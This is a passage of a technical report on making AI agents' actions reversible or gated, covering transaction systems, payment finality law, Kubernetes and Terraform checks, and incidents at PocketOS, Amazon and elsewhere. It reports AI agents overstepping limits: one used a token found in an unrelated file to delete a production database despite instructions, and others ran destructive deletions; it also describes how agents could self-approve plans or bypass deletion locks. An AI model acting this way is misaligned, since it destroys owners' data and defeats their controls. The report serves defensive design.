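Atomix differs from checkpoint replay when actions are irreversible. In 500 trials, a task failed or became invalid after the agent had asked to send an email. Atomix leaked none of these emails, while checkpoint replay leaked 200, because rerunning a workflow can send its messages again. A method that relied on compensation leaked 400. In a parallel test, all the methods released the 500 valid emails, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking every email. Two older techniques also leaked nothing, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of special code for each tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

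#### What Atomix has to assume

These results assume that every call with an effect passes through an adapter, that the adapters describe the calls correctly, and that the orchestrator never raises a frontier too early. The labels matter most for irreversible actions. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent. An adapter that lists too many resources only makes agents wait longer, but one that lists too few can let two agents overwrite each other's changes.

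Atomix also can't make two irreversible actions happen together. It releases them one after the other, so if the second keeps failing, the first has already happened, and Atomix can only record which one went out. The prototype runs as a single process on one machine, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that actions happen exactly once if a distributed version crashes.

### Cordon: judging the whole task

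Atomix checks when an effect may go out, but leaves its content to an optional check that the developer supplies. *Cordon* focuses on whether that content is acceptable. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the summary, and therefore the message, may reveal the key. A gate that checks only the last call could easily miss this, particularly if the summary no longer contains the key word for word.

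Cordon treats a task as one transaction. The agent's changes to files go into a private copy, and its messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. At the end, it checks this chain against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. If the chain passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the actions in the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

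The evaluation used 45 workflows that each contained a violation. Plain execution let all 45 through, imitations of existing defences caught 14 in time, and Cordon caught all 45. The researchers built the imitations themselves, which makes the comparison less decisive, but the result still supports the narrower claim that some violations are visible only across several steps. The drawback for the user is that a message that could have gone out in the first minute has to wait until the task is ready to commit.

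*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) also checks the work of data-analysis agents before committing it. The check relies partly on the language model's confidence in its own decisions and code. That may be good enough for a draft analysis, which the agent can redo, but it would be a weak basis for releasing a payment.

### Undoing after a failure

Few systems can undo their actions. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, 27 have a rollback mechanism. These mechanisms variously restore the agent's own stored information, compensate for a half-finished workflow, or undo an effect on the outside world. The survey describes the last as rarer still but doesn't count it separately. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored information has gone bad, or what resources it takes. The survey is approximate and not exhaustive, but most of its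 search rounds looked specifically for rollback and related topics, so the low number is probably not an accident of the search.

Robust Agent Compensation, the extension that logs tool calls and reverses them after a failure, is one of the few systems built for this purpose. Unlike Atomix and Cordon, it does not hold back any tool calls. It also needs tools to be paired with the ones that reverse them. Developers can supply these pairs, but in most of the tests Perera and colleagues had a language model infer them.

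In the hardest test, an agent books flights for three people, and the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. Agents with the extension succeeded in two of three attempts, while agents without it failed every time. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the extension failed in all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to conclude much about the models, but agents evidently can't yet cancel the earlier bookings reliably.

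A lost acknowledgement could also cause errors in the extension. Its published pseudocode retries an action without using a key or checking whether the first attempt worked. If an airline sells a seat but its reply is lost, the retry may buy a second one. If the retries also fail, the log lists the booking as failed, and a rollback that reverses only actions logged as completed would leave the customer with the seat.

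## Payments, trades and contracts

If the shop's agent charges a customer's card twice, the customer's chance of getting the second $40 back depends on the card network's rules and consumer law. For money, shares and contracts, statutes and the rulebooks of payment systems, rather than the agent's software, determine when an action can no longer be undone. Two transfers that look the same in an agent's software can therefore be recoverable for very different lengths of time.

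### From instruction to settlement

A bank transfer starts with an instruction to pay a certain sum to a certain account. The bank accepts the instruction, usually by acting on it, for example by sending its own payment order to the next bank. In clearing, the banks exchange the details of their payments and work out what each owes the others. In settlement, they pay each other, often through accounts at a central bank.

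In the US, a sender's main deadline for cancelling a payment is when the bank accepts it. This rule comes from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which mainly covers wire transfers between businesses and which each state enacts in its own version. Before acceptance, a sender can cancel if the message reaches the bank in time for it to act. After acceptance, under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, a cancellation works only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it without the bank's consent. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, the payment must also have been unauthorised or a listed type of mistake, such as a duplicate or an excessive amount. A duplicate wire transfer caused by a retry would qualify, but the bank could still refuse to cancel it. If the bank agrees, the sender may have to cover its losses from the cancellation, including lawyers'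 fees, according to Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018).

The bank also has to know that the cancellation is genuine. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-211. Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, if the sender and the bank use a security procedure, a cancellation has no effect unless it is verified through that procedure or the bank agrees to it. An agent with a credential for sending payments but none for cancelling them might therefore be unable to cancel a mistaken payment, even if it acts in time.

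A wire transfer order that the bank has not accepted expires at the close of the fifth business day after its execution or payment date. This sets a known limit on how late a pending request can still run, which few software services offer.

Under Article 5 of the EU's Settlement Finality Directive (1998), each payment system's rules define the moment after which neither a participant nor anyone else may revoke a transfer order. Systems that settle share trades must also define that moment, as well as the moment an order enters the system, according to ESMA's *Article 39 Settlement finality*. The directive's main purpose is to protect payment systems when a participant, typically a bank, becomes insolvent. If a court could unwind all the transfers a failed bank had made that morning, banks that had already passed the money on would be short of money. Gray treated a database commit as irreversible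 for much the same reason.

Even when a transfer is final, the directive lets people claim the money back after fraud or a technical error, as long as the original transfer stands. The repayment is then a second transfer, which is compensation in Gray's sense.

### Cards, instant transfers and blockchains

Cards have the longest recovery window of the common payment methods. The cardholder's bank authorises the purchase within seconds, and the money reaches the merchant's bank a day or more later. For months afterwards, the cardholder can dispute the payment, and the bank can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. The merchant may contest the chargeback but has often already shipped the goods, so reversing the payment may leave the merchant with a permanent loss.

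Instant transfers complete all four stages in a few seconds, at any hour. The sender's bank can still refuse or hold the payment before releasing it. After that, the sender can usually recover the money only if the recipient agrees to return it.

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central bank or operator. On Bitcoin, a transfer waits until one of these computers includes it in a block, a batch of transfers added to the ledger. Until then, the sender can often replace it with another transfer that pays a higher fee. Each later block makes a reversal less likely, and recipients of large sums traditionally wait for six blocks, or about an hour. Software largely determines when a transfer can no longer be undone, because the system's rules are themselves a program. A court can order the recipient to pay the money back, but no bank can reverse the entry.

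| Payment | Last chance to refuse | When it becomes final | How the money can come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business wire | Before the bank accepts | On acceptance, with narrow exceptions | The bank agrees to cancel, or the recipient repays |
| Card | When the cardholder's bank authorises it | When the dispute period ends, often after about 120 days | Refund or chargeback |
| Instant transfer | Before the sender's bank releases it | Within seconds | The recipient repays |
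| Bitcoin transfer | Before it enters a block | Gradually, over about an hour | The recipient repays |

Under the recovery-window inequality, a shop that checks its accounts once a week could catch a mistaken card payment in time to reverse it, but not a mistaken instant transfer. When an agent chooses the payment method, its choice also determines how long its owner has to notice an error.

### The check that US law requires before a trade

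Stock exchanges match orders within fractions of a second, so a broker has almost no time to recall a bad one. US law therefore requires a gate. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, from the US stock market regulator, applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange, including those that let customers trade under the broker's identifier. The broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject:

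- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders whose price or size is out of range, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- orders that break any rule that applies before an order is entered, or that involve shares the customer may not trade.

The controls must also restrict trading systems to authorised people and accounts, and send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

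These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the customer whose orders they check cannot loosen the limits. A broker may assign specific regulatory checks, but not financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. It must do so by written contract and remains responsible for those checks. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. The rule covers orders regardless of what produced them, so orders an AI agent places through a broker must pass the same checks as a human's.

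### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading by an automated order router. The router ran fixed code and was not an AI agent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into child orders, which it sent to the market. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A counter originally made Power Peg stop once a parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was filled.

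In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

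The router turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per parent order and 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks that it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also gained or lost.

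Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, so Knight spent most of the delay finding out what to stop. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

Knight's checks against erroneous orders came before the router, so they couldn't catch an error that arose inside it. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls immediately before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

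A capital limit that blocked orders would have helped too. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If the unwanted positions had built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight relied instead on a monitoring tool that showed positions only after the trades had happened. The tool sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, and its figures became inaccurate when volumes were high.

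Earlier checks could also have prevented the loss. The SEC mentions two that were missed: a second technician could have reviewed the installation, and staff could have acted on 97 automated emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, sent before the market opened. But each would have caught only this fault. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and had fixed only that system. A check on the router's output would have caught the excess orders whatever their cause. Knight agreed to pay a further $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

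### How agent payments record consent

The market access rule covers a trade's size, price and legality, but not whether the customer wanted it. Customer intent is the harder question when an agent shops for someone, because having the customer's card details doesn't show what the customer agreed to buy.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in 2025, records consent in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the customer is present, a purchase works as follows:

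1. The merchant signs a checkout, which records the purchase, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent passes the two mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model. The customer reads and signs them there.
3. The company that holds the customer's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
4. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the same checkout.

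Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short value that changes if anything in the checkout does. If the agent swaps an item after the customer has signed, the hashes no longer match and the merchant must refuse. All these checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to the agent.

A newer mode lets the agent buy while the customer is away. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The customer signs "open" mandates in advance, which might allow two tickets at up to $150 each. Later the agent signs "closed" mandates for particular tickets, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the limits. The customer has agreed to the limits but hasn't seen the purchase,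 so the agent could buy two $149 seats behind a pillar and still pass the checks.

The same open mandate could also authorise several purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous one has been rejected. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the protection is weak unless the merchant or payment companies also track used mandates.

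In a dispute, the mandates and signed receipts can serve as evidence of what the customer and each company saw. The specification doesn't cover how a bank should weigh them. AP2 adds checks before a payment but doesn't change when the payment becomes final. The first version supported cards, whose payments are easier to reverse than the instant bank transfers and digital currencies planned for later.

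AP2 was still far from a settled standard in 2026. In April, Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, where a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is developing it further. Lumar, a software vendor, rated its adoption as "early pilots" in its July guide, *AP2*. Meanwhile, card networks have started their own schemes. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live agent payments in Europe with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can take part.

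EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for feedback. The framework would let the companies involved in a payment look up what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The same article cites a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Bacudo's *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (2026) reports that an industry group began a year-long programme in November to recommend policies for six Asia-Pacific markets, where liability rules are increasingly fragmented.

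### Errors made with someone else's software

For some mistaken orders, US contract law lets the buyer cancel only if the seller offered no chance to correct the error. The rule is in section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses "electronic agent" for any program that acts without human review, including an ordinary web shop.

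Suppose a customer wants 100 parts but types 1,000 into a supplier's automated order form. The customer can undo the order if the form offered no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have used or benefited from them. The supplier can't exclude this right by contract, but can prevent it from arising by adding a confirmation screen that repeats the quantity before the order goes through.

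The customer's right can also end early. If the customer bought a confidential report, reading it may already count as a benefit they can't give back.

The rule protects only individuals who make the error themselves while dealing with another party's software. If the customer's own AI agent enters 1,000 instead of 100, this would count as a system error under the act's official commentary. The customer then has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake, even if the supplier's form had no confirmation screen, unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error.

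## Cloud infrastructure and delayed deletion

Cloud providers rent out computers and storage over the internet. Unlike banks, they mostly decide for themselves how long a mistake stays reversible, because deleting a customer's database is a step in their own software. In April 2026, within days of one customer's loss, the provider Railway lengthened the recovery window for disks deleted through its API from zero to 48 hours.

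### Desired and actual state

Many cloud commands only change a record, and other programs then carry out the change. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a group of computers (a cluster), stores a description of what should be running, called the desired state. Programs called controllers keep comparing the desired state with the actual state and act to close the gap. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat. Turning the dial only sets a target temperature, and the thermostat then switches the heating on or off to reach it.

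Suppose the shop's desired state lists three copies of its website. If an agent stops one copy, a controller soon starts a replacement. If the agent instead changes the three to zero, the controllers stop all the copies. Restarting them generally doesn't help, because the controllers will stop them again, so someone has to correct the desired state. Some controllers also act outside the cluster, for example by renting more machines.

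A gate for such commands therefore belongs just before the server stores the new description, when nothing has yet happened to any running program.

### A Kubernetes request, step by step

Suppose the agent asks the cluster to run a new version of the website. The request goes to the API server, which handles it in this order, according to Kubernetes and its page on extending these checks, *Dynamic Admission Control*:

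1. **Authentication.** The server checks the credential and attaches a username to the request.
2. **Authorisation.** The server checks whether this user may perform this action on this object. If several authorisation modules are running, one approval is enough.
3. **Admission checks that may alter the request.** They can fill in missing values, such as a memory limit, or refuse the request.
4. **Validation.** The server checks that the resulting object is well formed.
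5. **Admission checks that may only refuse.** They see the object as the server will store it, and a single refusal stops the request.
6. **Storage.** The server writes the object to its database, which is the commit.
7. **Action.** Controllers read the new desired state and start the new version.

Authorisation covers who may do what to which object, but only admission checks can read the object's contents. A rule such as "no website may run without a memory limit" therefore has to be an admission rule. It also has to be checked after the alterations, because a later alteration could break it. For the same reason, the shop's refund has to be checked after other software fills in the amount, which happens after the tool call.

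An admission check on a deletion receives a copy of the existing object, so it could block the deletion of anything labelled "production". But admission checks don't cover requests that only read, so an agent that reads a password stored in the cluster has to pass only the first two steps.

Administrators can also leave gaps by accident. If a check applies only to objects with a certain label, users may be able to avoid it by changing the label. Some objects can be reached through several versions of the API. By default, a check written for one version also covers equivalent versions, but if an administrator restricts it to exact matches, requests through other versions bypass it.

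#### When a check is unreachable

Admission checks often run as separate programs, which can crash or respond too slowly. The API server waits 10 seconds by default, and administrators can choose any limit from 1 to 30 seconds. If a check crashes or times out, a setting called the failure policy determines what the server does. Under "Fail", the default, the server refuses the request, so the check fails closed. Under "Ignore", the server skips the check and continues processing the request.

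"Fail" is the safer choice for a gate, but it can disrupt the whole cluster. In *Admission webhooks*, abd-ulbasit calls this setting, combined with too broad a scope, the classic way to take down a cluster. For example, if the check must approve every new program and itself runs in the cluster, a crash can prevent the cluster from starting a replacement for the check. "Ignore" avoids this, but it lets anyone who can overload the check get past it. A narrow check that covers only dangerous changes, such as deletions in production, can use "Fail" with much less disruption.

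### Terraform: plans and stale records

HashiCorp's Terraform applies desired state to a customer's whole cloud account. The user describes the desired infrastructure in configuration files, and Terraform records what it manages in a state file. The "plan" command works out what Terraform would have to create, change or delete to match the configuration, and the "apply" command makes those changes.

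HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that "apply", when run without a saved plan, creates a new plan and prompts the user to approve it. The "auto-approve" option skips the prompt. Passing a saved plan also skips it, because Terraform treats passing the file as approval. This works well when a human reads the plan before a script applies it. But an agent that can run both "plan" and "apply" can save a plan and then approve it by passing the file to "apply".

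A saved plan may be hours old when someone applies it. A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, started by kansberry, explains how Terraform detects a stale plan. Each new version of the state file gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan includes the number of the version it was based on. If the numbers differ when someone applies the plan, Terraform rejects it. Suppose the shop's agent saves a plan based on version 41, and a colleague then adds a server through Terraform, which creates version 42. The agent now has to make a new plan.

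This comparison covers only Terraform's own record. If the colleague had added the server through the provider's website, the state file would still be at version 41 and the plan would pass. HashiCorp therefore recommends that anyone using "auto-approve" make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform.

#### A deletion caused by the wrong state file

A wrong state file can do more damage than a stale plan. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes losing an online course platform's production database this way in February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was using Claude Code to deploy a different website. He had added that site to the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

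Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete them and meanwhile copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, and then ran "terraform destroy" to finish the clean-up. That command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the course platform.

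The check for stale plans couldn't have helped, because the agent wasn't applying a saved plan. A human reading the list of resources to be destroyed would probably have recognised the database. Grigorev had caught the first mistake by reading such a list, but he let the "destroy" command run because deleting through Terraform sounded logical to him.

The database's automatic backups disappeared with it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

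### Making deletion slower

Providers and their customers can make deletions slower or easier to reverse in several ways. The simplest is soft deletion, which keeps deleted data recoverable for a grace period. The workplace software company Atlassian committed to soft deletion across all its systems after a mass deletion of its own.

Versioned storage keeps the old copy whenever someone overwrites or deletes a file. Grigorev turned this on for his new backups. He also enabled deletion protection, a lock that someone must remove before deleting the database. The lock adds a command before deletion but no recovery window after it. Grigorev concedes that an agent with enough permissions could also run that command, but he values the extra step. The lock would probably stop an agent that deletes the wrong thing by mistake, but not one that treats the lock as one more error to fix.

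Deleting an encryption key requires more caution than deleting most data, because it can make everything encrypted with that key unreadable, including backups. AWS therefore waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a customer's key, with 30 as the default. The owner can cancel the deletion at any time during this period. After that, the loss is permanent, with a few exceptions.

The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. Programs that need it start to fail, and the owner can set an alarm for attempts to use it. In the recovery-window inequality, the long wait before deletion makes $W$ large, and the early failures shorten the time to notice.

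The warning doesn't always come. A running service may already have a working key in memory and not need the main key again until it restarts. Some keys come in pairs, with a public half that anyone can download and use to encrypt. People using the public half get no warning and can go on encrypting messages that nobody will be able to read. AWS also doesn't record how much data a key protects, so the owner has to work this out from past usage.

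Whoever schedules the deletion also chooses the waiting period, so an agent could pick the minimum of seven days. AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* describes a setting that lets administrators restrict this choice. Another AWS service, for payment keys, allows 3 to 180 days, with a default of seven, so the length is evidently a design decision rather than a technical limit.

A delay helps only if the owner can cancel during it. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* explains that when someone deletes an object, the server may at first only mark it for deletion. If a program is still using a storage volume, Kubernetes waits until the program stops before removing the volume. Nobody can withdraw the deletion in the meantime, so staff can only copy the data elsewhere while the program is still running. The object's deletion therefore becomes irreversible when the server accepts the request, even if the removal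 happens days later. An AWS key, by contrast, becomes unusable at once, but the loss becomes permanent only when the waiting period ends.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The company's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the date as 24 April, but a news report in the same database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25".

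The agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to the entire account. The agent used it to send a single "volumeDelete" request to Railway's API. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

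Railway's server worked as designed. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, explains that the API runs any command from a caller with a valid token, behavior that automated scripts have long relied on. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. The server accepted the token regardless of how the agent had obtained it.

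Cursor and PocketOS had both instructed the agent not to run destructive commands without being asked. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. It does suggest that the agent had the instructions, which evidently didn't stop the request.

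#### The backups and the recovery

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume would delete them. The most recent copy stored elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, and on Saturday morning its customers had no record of reservations for people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

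More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it later recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the API call had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

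Another customer had lost a volume through the same API command eleven days earlier. On 13 April, antjanlaban reported in *Postgres volume lost* having two volumes attached in the same place and mistakenly deleting the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to volumes deleted through the dashboard, Railway's website for managing an account. After a dashboard deletion, the owner also received an email with a link for restoring the volume. Nobody in the public thread mentioned disaster backups, and the thread closed without any sign of a recovery.

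Railway's staff described the same command as final on 13 April, but it turned out to be reversible two weeks later. Grigorev's database was also restored from a copy that the customer couldn't see. Customers can't plan around such copies, because the provider hasn't promised that they exist or that restoring them will take a certain time. When deciding what an agent may do, it is safer to count only the provider's published recovery window.

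#### Which permissions the token could have had

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, and says that the right one existed but Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

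Both may be partly right, because they describe different limits. The narrower tokens restrict where a caller can act, while Crane also wanted to restrict which operations it can perform. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented this deletion. But managing the production site's domains requires a token that works in production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token couldn't delete a production volume.

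#### What Railway changed

Railway now keeps volumes for 48 hours after they are deleted through the API, as it already did for deletions through the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* gives the PocketOS incident as the reason. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

This would have been enough for Crane, who publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but not for the shop in the earlier example, whose staff took 62 hours to notice a Friday-evening deletion. A small company that doesn't work weekends would need a longer window, or at least a warning like the dashboard's email.

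The window also protects only against the deletion of a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing data through a command inside the database. That command leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted volume to restore. Complete mediation would require protecting against such commands too.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of operations. This connection is safer, but it doesn't remove old tokens from files, and the agent at PocketOS looked for a token in the files it could access. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too optimistic.

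Newer models still make such mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake") (Antipov, July 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

### The Amazon dispute

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused an AWS interruption in December 2025 that affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. The table compares its account, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, with Amazon's replies.

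| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role caused a brief interruption |
| How serious was it? | A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours | One service in one of 39 regions was affected, and no customers enquired about it |
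| Who was at fault? | The agent acted without intervention, and an employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" | The user; AI's involvement was a coincidence |
| What could the agent do? | It had the same permissions as its operator, and nobody else had to approve the changes | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected"; Kiro asks before acting by default |
| Was there a second incident? | Yes, involving another Amazon AI tool | Not at AWS |

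The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon didn't say in its public statement how long the interruption lasted or whether Kiro decided to delete the environment. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The main disagreement is over whether to blame the agent's decision or the permissions that let the agent carry it out.

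Amazon is right that a human with the same role could have caused the same interruption, but this doesn't show that a human would have. An engineer with overly broad permissions may never use most of them, while an agent may try any command that seems to solve its problem. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

Amazon's later statements don't settle the matter either. After further outages in March 2026, it said that only one had involved AI, and that AI wasn't the cause. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

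Both accounts of the December interruption imply that Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions. The PocketOS agent similarly got its permissions from a token that someone had created for another job. In both cases, the permission check could show only that the credential allowed the action, not whether an engineer meant to delete something or an agent had decided to do so on its own.

After the interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, so that a second person can refuse. Kiro asks for permission by default, which gives engineers a similar chance to refuse, but they can turn this off, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them. Giving the agent its own role, without permission to delete production systems, would not depend on anyone's attention. It would have prevented the deletion that the Financial Times describes, whoever was to blame.

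## Industrial control and its safety systems

Controllers in refineries, factories and power grids open valves, start motors and switch power lines. Engineers call such equipment operational technology (OT), which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A wrong command in a plant can release petrol or toxic gas, and the release can't be undone. Many plants therefore have a separate safety system that monitors the process itself and shuts it down if the process becomes dangerous, regardless of who or what gave the command.

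### From a recommendation to a valve

Suppose an AI optimiser at a chemical plant calculates that a tank should hold more liquid. Its recommendation passes through several layers before the level rises. The times below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Layer | What it does | Typical time | What can stop a bad setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Calculates a new target level | Minutes to hours | Its own list of limits |
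| Operator or supervisory system | Sends the target to the controller | Seconds to minutes | A human who refuses, or a permitted range |
| Programmable controller | Calculates how far to open the valve | Milliseconds to a second | Limits and interlocks in its program |
| Actuator | Moves the valve | Seconds to a minute | A safety system that cuts its power or air supply |
| Process | The tank fills | Seconds to hours | Nothing, though a wall around the tank may contain a spill |

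A widely used model of plant networks numbers their layers from 0, for sensors and actuators, to 5, for the company's business network. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, predictive models typically run on levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs) on levels 4 and 5. The LLMs may use data exported from the plant. An LLM that only receives exported data can affect a valve only through a human or another system.

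The programmable controller is a rugged computer that repeats a short cycle:

1. **Read inputs.** It copies the current sensor readings into memory.
2. **Run logic.** It uses the readings and the stored targets to calculate every output.
3. **Write outputs.** It sends the results to the actuators.

Suppose a controller keeps the level in a tank at a target of 8 metres and runs a cycle every 100 milliseconds. Halfway through a cycle, the supervisory system changes the target to 8.5 metres. In the next cycle, the controller reads a level of 8 metres, calculates that it is half a metre too low, and signals the inlet valve to open further. The signal changes within about 0.2 seconds, but the valve takes several seconds to move and the level may take an hour to reach the new target. If someone restores the old target within the first minute, the level will have barely changed. In a small, fast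 process, such as a compressor, there might be only a second or two to correct a wrong target.

The controller's logic is the last place to refuse a new target before the controller acts on it. It can cap the target level at 9 metres, for example, or limit how fast the target changes. A cap in the controller also applies to values that an operator mistypes or another program writes, which a cap in the optimiser would miss.

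#### Advice, targets and direct actuation

If an AI system only gives advice, an operator has to enter the values it recommends. If the system can change targets itself, the controller still regulates the process, so the valve closes again once the level in the tank reaches 8.5 metres.

With direct actuation, the AI system chooses the valve position itself, say 60% open. This usually requires switching off the controller's own regulation of that valve, which would otherwise overwrite the command in the next cycle. A wrong position then persists until the AI system, an operator or a safety function changes it, and if the AI system freezes, the valve may stay where it was. The AI system's outputs also need their own limits, because a limit on the target level no longer has any effect.

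### Select-before-operate

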